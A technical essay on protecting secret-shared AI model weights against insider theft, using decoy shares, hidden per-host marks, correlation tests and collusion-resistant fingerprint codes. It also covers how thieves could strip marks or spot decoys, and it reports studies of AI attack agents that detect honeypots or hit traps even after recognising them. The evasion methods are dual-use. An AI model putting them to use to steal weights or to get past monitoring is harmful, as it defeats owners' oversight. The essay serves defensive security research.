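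A fake is much easier to pass off when almost any random number will do. Coinkite's *Version 4.1.0 Released (Seed XOR Feature)* describes how a commercial product splits the 24 words that control a Bitcoin wallet into two or more parts. Each part is itself a valid set of 24 words for a different wallet, where the owner can put a little money as "honeypot funds". Someone who finds one part can open a real wallet and may not suspect that other parts exist. If they spend the money, the owner can see it in Bitcoin's public ledger. A single share of a model doesn't open anything, so its owner can't bait it in the same way.

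### Decoys that fit together

A simpler remedy is to give each decoy a partner at the other host, so that the two add up to the weights of a decoy model.

One shortcut is to build the decoy from the real share. Tompa and Woll showed that a cheater in Shamir's scheme can alter a genuine share so that the recovered secret is exactly one too low. That value is almost always legal, and the cheater doesn't need to know the secret. An owner could do something similar by adding 15 to the second host's 93 to get 108. Combined with the first host's real 200, this gives a weight of 52 instead of 37, so the decoy passes the check without needing a new partner.

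The shortcut would be a serious mistake, because anyone at the second host could subtract 93 from 108 and learn that the real and decoy weights differ by 15. If the decoy were a model that anyone can download, an insider who recognised it could work out every real weight from that host's files alone. An insider who didn't recognise it would still notice that the two files differ by suspiciously small amounts. The owner therefore has to split the decoy model with fresh random numbers, which means storing a separate decoy at every host.

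Research on secret sharing usually treats whoever makes a false share as the attacker. *On the equivalence of authentication codes and robust (2,2)-threshold schemes* (2019) defines a two-share scheme as ε-secure if neither holder can alter a share so that the pair gives a wrong but valid secret with probability above ε. *Coding Theorems for a (2,2)-Threshold Scheme with Detectability of Impersonation Attacks* (2010) considers forgers who have not seen the real shares. With decoys, the owner forges the shares and the thieves check them, so a scheme that is better at detecting false shares makes it harder for the owner to create convincing decoys. Matched decoys avoid this problem because they are genuine shares of a different secret.

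*Deniable Secret Sharing* (Canetti, Damgård and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal theory of such decoys. In its schemes, shareholders under pressure can produce fake shares that open to a chosen false message. The strongest property, "fake hiding", means that somebody with a complete set of shares cannot tell whether any are fake. A construction based on Shamir's scheme achieves this if the number of fakers reaches the threshold and the adversary sees too few real shares to rebuild the secret. The paper also proves that fake hiding is impossible when the fakers are a minority, even if they coordinate.

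A model owner meets the first condition, because the owner makes all the shares and can coordinate every fake. The second condition fails, because the thieves have a full set of real shares among their files. The owner can therefore add decoy models alongside the real one but cannot replace it with them. With 19 decoy models and one real one, the thieves have 400 possible pairs of shares from two hosts. The check on size reduces these to 20, and one of them is the real model.

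### How good should the decoy model be?

The thieves can now load all 20 models and ask each one some questions. A decoy made of small random numbers fails at once. An old or small model takes a little longer to detect, but its answers to hard questions soon expose it. A decoy that passes every test is itself a good model, so the owner would be leaving a good model where thieves could take it.

Suppose the real model answers 80% of a set of hard questions correctly and the decoy answers 60%. Thieves who have both models need about 90 questions for the gap between the scores to reach three standard errors. If the decoy scores 78%, they need about 7,500 questions, but choosing it by mistake loses them only two percentage points of accuracy. A decoy that scores closer to the real model is harder to detect, but the thieves also lose less by using it.

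An owner who uses an open-weight model as the decoy loses nothing if it is stolen, because anyone can already download it. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, writes that the largest of these models approach the strongest proprietary systems. But thieves can download the same models and compare the weights. Even if the owner first trains the decoy further, so that the weights no longer match exactly, the thieves may still notice how close they are.

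The owner could also use a model that works well in most respects but is unreliable where mistakes matter most. Russinovich trained eight open-weight models to behave normally until somebody strips out their safety refusals, and then to answer dangerous questions fluently but with critical errors. Seven of the eight met the targets set in advance. In those seven, a judge rated between 51% and 90% of the answers to such questions as fatally flawed.

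This makes it more plausible that a decoy could pass a quick inspection and still be of little use for a particular purpose. But the experiment covered a narrow class of questions, and thieves who want a model to write software can test it by running the programs it writes. Asking the same question many times and combining the answers also recovered some correct ones. The method fails completely if the original model is publicly available, and the altered weights don't alert anyone to a theft.

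Thieves can often check a stolen model against the real one, which is a better check than a test set. If the hosts serve the real model to the public, anyone with an account can ask it the same questions and compare the two models' answers. Juels and Ristenpart warn that honey encryption fails when the attacker has this sort of side information. Their fake RSA keys, for example, fool only attackers who don't know the matching public key. The owner's systems do receive the thieves' questions, but a few hundred ordinary questions among millions will hardly stand out, and the thieves can also use answers they saved months earlier.

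Other schemes that rely on decoys have the same problem. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) concerns hiding a real computation among fake ones. Its security bound assumes that the fakes are believable, because the cryptography cannot guarantee it. For example, if somebody claims to be checking the quality of photographs, a fake that measures brightness is believable, but one that computes a cryptographic hash is not.

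### Fake passwords and a server that checks them

Fake passwords can work even if a thief can rule some of them out. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing 19 fake passwords alongside each user's real one. The login computer keeps all 20 in scrambled form and has no record of which is real. A separate server, the "honeychecker", stores only the real password's position in the list. If the real password is at position 13 and somebody logs in with the one at position 7, the login computer sends the 7 to the honeychecker, which compares it with 13 and raises an alarm. The honeychecker never receives any passwords, so someone who broke into it alone could not log in as anyone.

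If the fakes are perfectly convincing, a thief who steals the password file and unscrambles all 20 passwords has a 5% chance of picking the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. Juels and Rivest call this ideal "perfectly flat". It is hard to reach because people choose passwords that mean something. In Juels and Rivest's example, the real password "57*flavors" stands out beside the fakes "57*flavrbn" and "57*flavctz". *How Much Does GenoGuard Really "Guard"?* cites a finding that attackers could pick out the real password 30% of the time instead of 5%.

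Even then, 70% of attempts would set off the alarm. Juels and Rivest think that even a 25% chance of an alarm might be enough to reveal large-scale use of a stolen file. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) notes that no major login platform has adopted honeywords in over a decade, and calls for more research on flatness, integration and reliability.

A lone decoy share takes no effort to make perfectly flat, meaning indistinguishable from a real one, because real shares have no meaning to imitate. But it has no honeychecker. A stolen password is useless until somebody types it into the login page, and each attempt risks an alarm. Thieves with 20 candidate models can test them all on their own machine with no risk of an alarm, and keep every model that works.

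Tompa and Woll also used decoys that depend on an honest participant, so they don't protect a secret when every participant is a thief. Their scheme deals with cheaters who hand in false shares when a group meets to rebuild a secret, so that only they learn it. The dealer shares a long series of values, all but one of which are a known dummy, and the group rebuilds them one by one until the real secret appears. The cheaters don't know when that will be, and if they hand in false shares too early, the result is almost certainly an illegal value and the honest members stop. With 100 values, the cheaters have only about a 1% chance of choosing the right moment.

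The owner could try to get a signal from the decoy model itself, for instance by training it to mention a web address or a fake key that the owner monitors. This would work only if someone visited the address or tried the key, and thieves testing 20 models in private would have good reason not to.

An owner who wanted a true equivalent of the honeychecker could keep one share and take part in every computation, so that nobody could run the model without the owner's server. But under additive sharing, anyone who pooled the shares from all the other hosts would get only noise. As long as the owner's share stayed safe, there would be no theft of the weights for the decoys to detect.

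## Can each host's share carry a hidden mark that names the host?

The owner adds a mark to each host's share before sending it out and records which mark went to which host. Anyone who pools the shares gets the marks along with the weights. Thieves can't throw the marks away as they can decoys they have tested in private, because the marks are in the numbers they want to steal. Unlike traceable secret sharing, the cryptographic approach to naming a leaking holder, a mark still works when the thieves have every share they need. To read it, the owner needs the recovered weights or at least some answers from the recovered model.

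### A mark that the host cannot see

Take the weight 37 again, with shares of 200 and 93 modulo 256. Before sending out the second share, the owner adds a mark of 1, so the host receives 94. If *s* is the unmarked share and the owner chooses the mark *m* without regard to the random draw, then for every number *b*,

Pr[*s* + *m* = *b*] = Pr[*s* = *b* − *m* mod 256] = 1/256.

A marked share is therefore exactly as random as an unmarked one. However long the host studies its file, it can't learn what the mark is or whether there is one. The same is true of a pattern of marks spread over a million weights, or all of them.

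The shares now add up to 294, which is 38 modulo 256, so the recovered weight is one too high. If the owner also adds 1 to the first host's share, the result is 39. In general, the thieves recover the original weights plus the first and second hosts' patterns.

The hosts' own service runs on the same slightly wrong weights, so the marks have to be small. In the 64-bit encoding described earlier, which multiplies each weight by 65,536, a mark of 13 changes a weight by about 0.0002. If a typical weight is around 0.02, that is a 1% change. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, added a small amount of random noise to one layer of several language models and found essentially no loss of quality.

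With just two hosts, the owner learns nothing new from the marks, because the thieves must have had both shares. Marks are useful when the thieves could have chosen among several hosts. A large service might run the same model on 500 pairs of hosts, and without marks the owner would not know which pair the thieves had stolen it from.

Shamir's scheme also gives thieves a choice. Suppose any two of three hosts can recover a weight, and their shares are the heights of a secret straight line at the points 1, 2 and 3. The weight is the height at 0. Depending on which hosts take part, it equals

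2*s*₁ − *s*₂, or 3*s*₂ − 2*s*₃, or (3*s*₁ − *s*₃)/2.

Each formula applies the same factors to the marks, so the recovered weights show which two shares the thieves used. The owner must use even marks, because halving an odd number in modular arithmetic gives an enormous number instead of a fraction. The factors also grow with the threshold. Combining the first seven shares of a seven-of-ten scheme multiplies two of them and their marks by 35, which makes it harder to keep the marks harmless.

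### The correlation test

To look for a mark, the owner subtracts the original weights from the recovered ones. The difference contains the hosts' patterns plus any changes the thieves made. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) test whether such a difference correlates with a secret pattern, and the same test works for shares.

Suppose each host's pattern consists of marks of +*a* or −*a*, with random signs, at *n* secret positions. To test a host, the owner multiplies the difference at each position by the host's mark there and adds up the results. If the thieves used that host's share, every position contributes *a*² on average, for a total of *na*². If they didn't, the positive and negative products tend to cancel. Noise with a standard deviation of σ makes the total vary by about *a*σ√*n* either way, so in standard deviations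 the expected score is

*na*² / (*a*σ√*n*) = (*a*/σ) × √*n*.

If there are a million marked positions and the thieves add random noise ten times as large as the marks, the noise hides the mark at any one position. But the score over the whole pattern is 1/10 × √1,000,000 = 100. The partner's pattern adds a little noise, which lowers the score to about 99.5. Both hosts in the leaking pair score near 100, and nearly all the others score between −3 and 3.

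The owner might set the accusation threshold at 7. An uninvolved host has about a 1.3 in a trillion chance of exceeding it, so the chance that any of 1,000 such hosts does is about one in 800 million.

To bring the score below 7, the thieves would need to add noise 143 times as large as the marks. If the marks are 1% of a typical weight, that noise would be larger than the weights, and the model would stop working. Christ and colleagues prove more generally that removing such a mark requires a change nearly √*n* times as large as the one that made it. In their experiments on two language models, the strongest attack had to cut the quality of the model's text to 0 out of 100 before the detection rate fell to 50%.

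The proof assumes that the thieves have no better guess at the original weights than the marked ones. If they had an unmarked copy, they could use that instead. The owner therefore has to keep the original private, but storing a complete file of weights in one place is what secret sharing was supposed to avoid. The test needs only the original values at the marked positions, which the owner can keep offline. At eight bytes each, a million values take up 8 megabytes.

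Thieves can also weaken the marks by averaging several copies. If they bribe ten pairs of hosts and average the ten recovered models, each pattern shrinks to a tenth of its size. With the same noise as before, the scores fall from 100 to about 10, which is still above the threshold. With 15 copies they fall to 6.7, and the owner would miss most of the hosts. The owner can guard against this by marking more positions. With 100 million marked positions, a single copy scores 1,000, and an average of 100 copies still scores 10.

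Schemes that aren't designed to resist collusion can fail much sooner. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that several users of an image generator can easily merge their copies into one whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs.

### Comparing copies

Insiders may be able to find the marks before they pool anything. Suppose three hosts store replicas of the second share, all made from a base share of 93, and the marks change these to 94, 92 and 94. Each number looks random on its own. But if the first two insiders compare files, they find a difference of 2 and know that one mark is +1 and the other is −1. Across the file, they will find such a difference at about half of the marked positions.

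The owner can prevent this by drawing fresh random numbers for each pair of hosts. If the first pair holds 200 and 94, the second pair might get 14 and 22, which again add up to 37 plus a mark, here −1. The difference between 94 and 22 is 72, which comes almost entirely from the random draws, so the insiders can't learn anything about the marks from it.

With fresh randomness, however, each share works only with its partner's. The 200 from the first pair and the 22 from the second add up to 222, which is unrelated to the weight. If a host breaks down, its partner can't work with a host from another pair. The marks also become less informative, because a leaked model always identifies both members of a pair, and one pattern per pair would identify them as well as two. With a common base share, any first-share host can work with any second-share host, and the marks show which two hosts' shares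 the thieves combined.

The owner also needs fresh randomness each time a host's mark changes. If the base share stays the same, a single insider can subtract last month's backup from this month's file and see where the mark changed.

Even fresh randomness protects only the shares. Once two pairs have each pooled their shares, the thieves can compare the two recovered models, which differ only in their marks. Boneh and Shaw studied this problem for documents, software, music and video in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. Colluders who compare their copies can find the places where they differ and alter the fingerprint there. Comparison doesn't reveal marks in places where the copies agree, and the "marking assumption" is that colluders leave those places unchanged. This assumption holds only roughly for weights, because thieves can add noise everywhere without knowing where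 the marks are.

Under this assumption, two thieves can't do much against the correlation test. Suppose each pair of hosts has its own pattern of random signs, and two pairs have recovered the model. Their marks agree at about half the positions, and the thieves leave those unchanged. At the other half the marks are opposite, so any value that lowers one pair's score raises the other's by the same amount. If an intact copy scores 100, the two scores still add up to about 100 at the same level of noise, so at least one is about 50 or more.

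Three thieves can do far better. Their marks all agree at a quarter of the positions. At every other position, two marks have the same sign and the third has the opposite sign, which the thieves use in the final copy. Each thief's mark then matches the final copy at half the positions (the quarter where all three agree and the quarter where that thief's sign is the odd one out) and has the wrong sign at the other half, so all three scores drop to about zero. Adding more positions doesn't help.

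An owner who expected this trick could still detect it. The odd sign out always equals the product of the three signs, so the owner could multiply the patterns three at a time and test each product. With 1,000 pairs, that takes about 166 million tests, and another trick might need a different test.

### Codes that withstand collusion

Boneh and Shaw designed codes that can identify at least one colluder if the group is small enough, whatever rule the group follows. The number of positions grew roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square and proved that no code can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

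Blayer and Tassa describe the scheme in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*. For each position, the owner draws a probability *p*, with values near 0 and 1 more likely than those in the middle, then gives each recipient a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise.

When a stolen copy turns up, the owner looks only at the positions where the copy has a 1. A recipient with a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one with a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points. If *p* is 0.1, an innocent recipient gains 3 points a tenth of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time, which averages to zero.

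The uneven probabilities stop the odd-one-out trick from working. At a position where *p* is 0.1, three colluders will usually all have a 0 and can't change it. If one of them has a 1 and they put it in the copy, that colluder gains 3 points while the other two lose only two-thirds of a point in total.

Tardos's code needs

*m* = 100*c*² × ln(1/ε) positions, with the logarithm rounded up,

where *c* is the largest number of colluders it has to handle and ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For *c* = 3 and ε = 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is 20.7, which rounds up to 21, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 21 = 18,900 positions. The owner accuses anyone with more than 20 × 3 × 21 = 1,260 points. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing any innocent one is at most one in a million.

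Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues note in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that the original proof covers only codes designed for seven or more colluders, so 18,900 positions is just a guide for three. For seven, the formula gives 102,900. In practice, much shorter codes may be enough. Škorić and colleagues estimate that a code about five times shorter is enough for typical error rates, and codes at least 16 times shorter worked in Blayer and Tassa's simulations. For three colluders, a code 16 times shorter would have under 1,200 positions.

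Each position in such a code must hold a bit that the owner can read reliably, and a single weight is too noisy for that. If the noise is ten times as large as the marks, the owner could spread each bit over 2,500 weights, which gives a score of √2,500 / 10 = 5 standard deviations per bit. The full code of 18,900 bits would then use about 47 million weights, less than 0.05% of a 100-billion-weight model.

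Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, put a Tardos-style code into real mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many "expert" subnetworks. The owner trains a bank of adapters, which are small changes to the weights, with one adapter for every possible symbol at each position of the code. The standard version has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, so the bank holds 64 adapters. To make a copy for a new customer, the owner picks 16 adapters, one for each position, and adds them to the weights, which takes a few seconds at most. Since this is only addition, the owner of a secret-shared model could add the adapters to one host's share.

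Liu and colleagues read the code by subtracting the original weights from the copy's and estimating how much of each adapter is in the difference. The estimates were above 0.9998 for adapters that were in the copy and around 0.0001 for the others. Across four tests and five models, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average, but one model's score on a set of maths problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%.

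Liu and colleagues also tested thieves who average their copies together. With 64 adapters and 100 customers, they could name every member of groups of up to 20. With 10,000 customers the limit fell to five, because different groups can produce nearly the same average. Using 128 adapters raised the limit for 100 customers to 64. These tests did not cover thieves who compare their copies and choose a value for each position, which is the attack Tardos's much longer code is built to withstand.

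### Rounding and further training

Thieves may damage the marks unintentionally by rounding the weights to a few bits each, as people often do to run a large model on cheaper hardware. Suppose the rounded values are 0.005 apart and each mark shifts a weight by 0.0002. Most weights round to the same value with or without the mark, but about one in 25 lies close enough to a rounding boundary for the mark to push it across. Those weights change by the full 0.005, or 25 times the mark, so the average effect of the marks is as large as before rounding.

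Rounding still adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, seven times the size of the marks. With a million positions, the score is nearly 140 despite this noise. Liu and colleagues could read all their marks from the weights even after ordinary rounding to two bits had made the models useless.

Further training, or fine-tuning, also changes the weights. If these changes are unrelated to the secret signs, they act as more noise. Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would remove the mark and could still read at least 98% of the code positions afterwards. However, they trained for only 300 steps with two examples each, and a well-funded thief could train for much longer.

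There is also evidence from longer training, but it comes from tests that recognise a model's family. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin, including heavily fine-tuned models. *SELF* (2025) could still recognise a Llama 2 model after fine-tuning had badly damaged it. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability under instruction tuning, rounding and the removal of weights. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based fingerprints became clearly weaker on some fine-tuned models.

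An owner could use such tests to recognize their model, but not to identify the hosts it came from, because all the marked copies belong to the same family and differ from one another far less than fine-tuning changes them. If thieves train the model long enough to make the marks unreadable, the owner may still be able to prove that the model is theirs.

### Reordering the neurons

Thieves who suspect a mark can more easily hide it by rearranging or rescaling the weights. They can swap two neurons in a layer of a neural network without changing how the layer works, as long as they move each neuron's connections with it. They can also multiply some weights by a constant and divide others by the same constant. *FNF* (2026) points out that these changes can hide a model from a direct comparison of weights without affecting its answers. The correlation test would then compare each mark with the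 wrong weight, and the score would fall to around zero.

The owner can usually put the neurons back in order first. Suppose each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and the thieves added noise a tenth as large as the weights. A neuron's weights will have a correlation of about 0.995 with their original version. Their correlation with any other neuron's weights will typically be within about 0.02 of zero, so a wrong match is unlikely. Once the neurons match, the owner can also work out any rescaling. Liu and colleagues align models in a similar way, and in their tests the adapters in a copy still scored 0.996 or more, while the others scored 0.001 or less.

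This requires the owner to compare whole neurons, so the original values at scattered positions are not enough. It would be better to put all the marks in a few layers and keep the original version of those layers.

Another solution is to put the mark in something that reordering does not change. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) did this in one of the first schemes for marking weights. The scheme trains an image classifier with an extra objective so that the owner can later read a message from one of its layers. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) explains that the scheme averages the weights over all the layer's filters, and an average doesn't depend on the filters' order. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for language models with a product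 of two sets of weights that reordering leaves unchanged.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, turned the attack into a marking method. They gave each user a copy with the neurons in a different order, which encoded a message identifying the user but left the model's answers practically the same. In a language model with 7 billion weights, they recovered the whole message after either fine-tuning the model or setting half its weights to zero. After they rounded the weights to three bits, a quick reading recovered 72% of the message and a full reading recovered all of it.

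But a thief can reorder the neurons as easily as the owner can, and Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user who knows the method can shuffle them again. The owner could then tell that the model was a copy, but not whose copy it was. The method also can't mark a single share, because both hosts have to store their numbers in the same order for the shares to add up to the weights. The order can therefore identify a pair of hosts, but not one host within the pair.

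### When the owner has only answers

All these tests need the stolen weights. If the thieves run the model behind a website, the owner can only ask it questions.

Christ and colleagues designed their marks to show up in the text a model writes. They change one number for each token (a word or part of a word) in the last layer, which makes the model slightly more likely to use some tokens and less likely to use others. The owner collects about 300 tokens of text and adds up the marks of the different tokens in it. If the total is high enough, the text probably came from the marked model.

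Block and colleagues' method can use marks in other layers. The owner works out which small changes to the original weights would make a given text more likely, then scores how closely the secret pattern matches the direction of those changes. If the text is unrelated to the pattern, the score follows a standard bell curve no matter who wrote it, so the owner knows how often the test gives a false alarm.

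Another approach is to train each copy to give particular answers to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose answers that are sensible but unusual, so that the questions look ordinary and the training does little harm to the model. In their standard setup, an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of giving the secret answer to any one question. If a suspect model gives the secret answer to all 20 of 20 questions, the chance of a coincidence is below one in 50 million by their formula. A question may be useless after the owner has asked it once, because whoever runs the suspect model can learn to block it, so it helps to have many. Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 questions and answers into a model with 8 billion weights without degrading its performance.

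Liu and colleagues can also read their code from a model's answers. They put secret trigger phrases before ordinary questions, which changes which experts the model uses and therefore the words it produces. With 128 questions per copy, they recovered the full code in 234 of 240 tests.

When a single answer gives only weak evidence, the owner can ask more questions. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) argues that the signal in each answer can be much fainter because evidence adds up across answers. If each answer contributes half a standard deviation, 200 independent answers give 0.5 × √200, or just over 7 standard deviations.

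For a secret-shared model, these tests can't distinguish a website running a stolen copy from one that quietly forwards its visitors' questions to the hosts' legitimate service. That service also runs on the marked weights, so its answers carry the same marks. The correlation test doesn't have this problem, because the legitimate service never gives anyone the weights.

Thieves who expect a correlation test can also train a new model on the stolen model's answers, a process called distillation. The new model's weights don't correspond to the old ones position by position, so the correlation test doesn't detect the mark. A mark in the answers might carry over to the new model, but it often doesn't. *JudgeStealer* (2026) reports a score of 6.9 for a model's marked output, where anything above 4 counts as a detection. Two models trained on that output scored −0.2 and −0.3.

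Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, get better results by choosing the words in each answer that will be easiest to detect in a model trained on that answer. But this works only while the owner controls how the model picks its words. Thieves with the full weights run the model themselves, so only marks in the weights can affect a model trained on its answers. Even if those marks did carry over, anyone with an account on the legitimate service could have trained the same model without stealing any shares.

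## Can a capable insider recognise and avoid the decoys?

Thieves who take a marked share take the mark with it, but they can leave a decoy behind if they recognise it. How easily they can recognise one depends on their job and what they have been told. Some insiders browse a host's storage for anything valuable. Others have been warned that some of the files are fake, but don't know which ones. Operators, who run the serving system (the software that loads the share and computes with it) or helped to plant the decoys, may know exactly which file is real. Researchers have run experiments on browsing and on warnings, but claims about operators rest mostly on argument.

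### What a warning changes

*Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016) looked at users, such as employees, who might misuse the data they work with. The researchers wrote a program to generate fake records, which they planted among real ones. In one study, users found it hard to tell the fake records from the real ones. In another, the researchers told users beforehand that the database contained honeytokens and that somebody would monitor them. To the researchers' surprise, the warning did not change how people behaved.

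If that holds at a share host, the owner doesn't have to keep the existence of decoys secret, only their identity. It also means a warning may not deter many people. But volunteers in a study risk much less than an employee who could lose a job or go to prison, so a warning at work might have more effect.

Professional attackers are a harder test for decoys. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa Study, in which 123 "red teamers", professionals who attack networks to find their weaknesses, each spent a day on a copy of the same simulated network with 50 real computers. For 60 of the participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked like real computers in a scan but did not respond to anything else, so every attack on them failed. About half the participants, some with decoys and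 some without, read a note saying that there might be deception on the network.

The warning did not help people avoid the decoys. Warned participants aimed Metasploit, a common attack tool, at 3.4 decoys on average, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants. The warned group also set off their first alarm sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning made people look for the deception. The warning did have some effect later in the attack, when only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. But everyone whose network had decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

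Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys. This person had been warned about deception and also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Another participant, who was warned about deception on a network that had none, wrote that they had spent most of the day on false trails.

The participants had only a day for work that more than half of them would normally spend at least a week on, and they faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. They also didn't know the network, so they had to scan it to find anything, and a single packet sent to a decoy set off an alarm. An administrator who already knows where the share is has no reason to scan. The study is therefore good evidence about intruders and browsing insiders, but weak evidence about the people who run a share host.

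### Knowing what a fake looks like

Knowing what gives a fake away is much more useful to an insider than knowing that fakes exist. Research on honeywords, the fake passwords stored beside a real one, shows the difference. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used 104 million leaked passwords to test the four main methods that Juels and Rivest had suggested for making honeywords. An attacker who knew only which passwords are popular picked the real one out of 20 on the first attempt 29% to 33% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Better statistical models raised this to between 34% and 49%.

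The attacker succeeded 57% to 68% of the time when given personal details about the user, such as a name and a birthday. Many people build passwords out of such details, including about half of the users in the leaked data from one Chinese shopping site.

Researchers have since looked for better ways to make fakes. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tested 210 prompts for generating honeytokens, including honeywords, with language models and reported promising results. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) found that honeyword generation methods still fall short when the attacker knows the user's passwords on other sites.

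Nobody can tell a real share from a decoy by its contents alone. But a share also has a name, a folder, a date and a record of who wrote it and when. The staff of a share host know what is normal for these details and could use them to spot a decoy, much as someone who has read a user's profile might pick out the real password among decoys because it contains the user's birthday.

Thieves can also recognise some fake keys. TruffleHog is a public tool that searches files for passwords and keys. Ayrey (2024) announced in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* that the tool can recognise decoy AWS keys from a popular free service without contacting Amazon. The service is run by Thinkst, the company behind the alarm in NVIDIA's decoy model. Before that, a thief could learn that a key was a decoy by asking Amazon whose it was, but asking set off the alarm.

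The tool does not cover keys from Thinkst's paid or self-hosted versions, and fake keys that a share owner creates in a private account would not be on its list either. Ayrey points out that the tool also helps defenders, who can now search their own systems without causing false alarms. But the tool is free to use, and Thinkst's free keys now raise an alarm only if the thief doesn't run it first.

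Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tried to make fake keys and configuration files more convincing by tailoring them to a particular company. For example, a fake key for an imaginary payments firm called Payflow comes with a user name that mentions the firm's payments service, where a template might have "admin". Weinberg ran 32 tailored tokens and 32 template tokens through three simulated scanners, which flagged an average of 13% of the tailored tokens and 39.1% of the template ones.

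The result is less impressive than it looks because Weinberg also wrote the scanners, and one of them flags tokens that lack the company's own terms, which PHANTOM inserts by design. The paper also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no humans took part, and the formula behind the figure also gives higher scores to tokens with the company's terms. The experiment shows that tailored tokens avoid the giveaways Weinberg had in mind. An employee of Payflow would also know whether the payments service uses a key like the decoy, and nobody tested whether the tokens would fool someone with that knowledge.

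Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, measured the value of specific knowledge more directly. They built an AI program that attacks networks, and ran one version with a description of the known signs of common honeypots and one without. The informed version correctly identified 97% of the honeypots, and the other only 19%. The informed version mistook the real service for a honeypot just 0.7% of the time. Both versions found almost the same evidence, so nearly all of the difference came from knowing how to interpret it.

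This may explain why the warnings had so little effect in the Tularosa Study. Being warned that there may be deception made experts suspicious of everything, including real machines, whereas a program given a list of signs sorted nearly all the machines correctly. The danger for a share owner is therefore an insider who knows one reliable sign, and the best sign is which file the service uses.

### AI agents that take the bait anyway

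An insider might give the whole job to an AI agent, and there is some evidence that AI attackers are easier to trap than people. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 AI models 174 short extracts of what an attacker sees, such as file listings and web responses, and asked what they would attack. According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models chose to attack the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red teamers in an earlier study. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

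The models may just have been less selective, since they also marked more of the genuine weaknesses (78%, against 44% for the humans). Choosing lines in a questionnaire is also very different from stealing a file when an alarm could lead to arrest. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that Horizon3.ai's chief executive acknowledged that a capable attacker may still recognise deception.

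Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes a more realistic test from November 2026, though Tracebit sells decoys. With ARTEX, an attacker only has to set a goal, and several AI agents plan and carry out the attack together. Tracebit ran a version of it 59 times, with six different models, in a replica of a company's AWS systems. The agents touched a decoy in every run. The median time before the first touch was under five minutes for five of the models and about 12 and a half minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

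The agents also reached their goal in only 11 of these runs, compared with 58 of 60 runs without traps. One of the nine traps, a fake security report, exploited the agents' caution by listing resources with real weaknesses and labelling them as honeypots. A share owner could similarly spread a false list of decoys that includes the real share, although an operator would soon see the service loading a share listed as a decoy.

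Tracebit attributes the 59 touches to broad searching, which gives an agent more chances to come across a decoy. These agents had to search because they started with limited permissions in an unfamiliar account. An operator could tell an agent exactly where the share is, or copy the file without using an agent.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) concludes that decoys have to be on the attacker's path. A small language model tried to steal data in 60 sessions. It succeeded in all 20 sessions on an unprotected system and in none of the 20 after ordinary security fixes. For the last 20, Ghifiardi kept the fixes and added a fake credential where real information used to leak. This detected the attacker in 19 sessions but prevented nothing that the fixes hadn't already prevented. An operator at a share host may only have to open one file, the real share, in which case there would be no decoy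 on their path.

### The odds of picking a decoy

Suppose a host stores 30 files that all look alike. Twenty are real, perhaps because the host keeps shares of several models or has cut one large share into pieces, and ten are decoys. An insider who browses takes three at random. Assume for now that copying a decoy always sets off an alarm and that the alarm always reaches the owner. Then the chance of an alarm is

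1 − (20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28) = 0.72, or 72%.

If the insider recognises and avoids five of the ten decoys, 25 files are left to choose from and the chance of setting off an alarm falls to 50%. If the insider recognises nine, only one of the remaining 21 files is a decoy, and the chance is 3/21, or about 14%. An operator who knows which files are real and takes only those never sets off an alarm.

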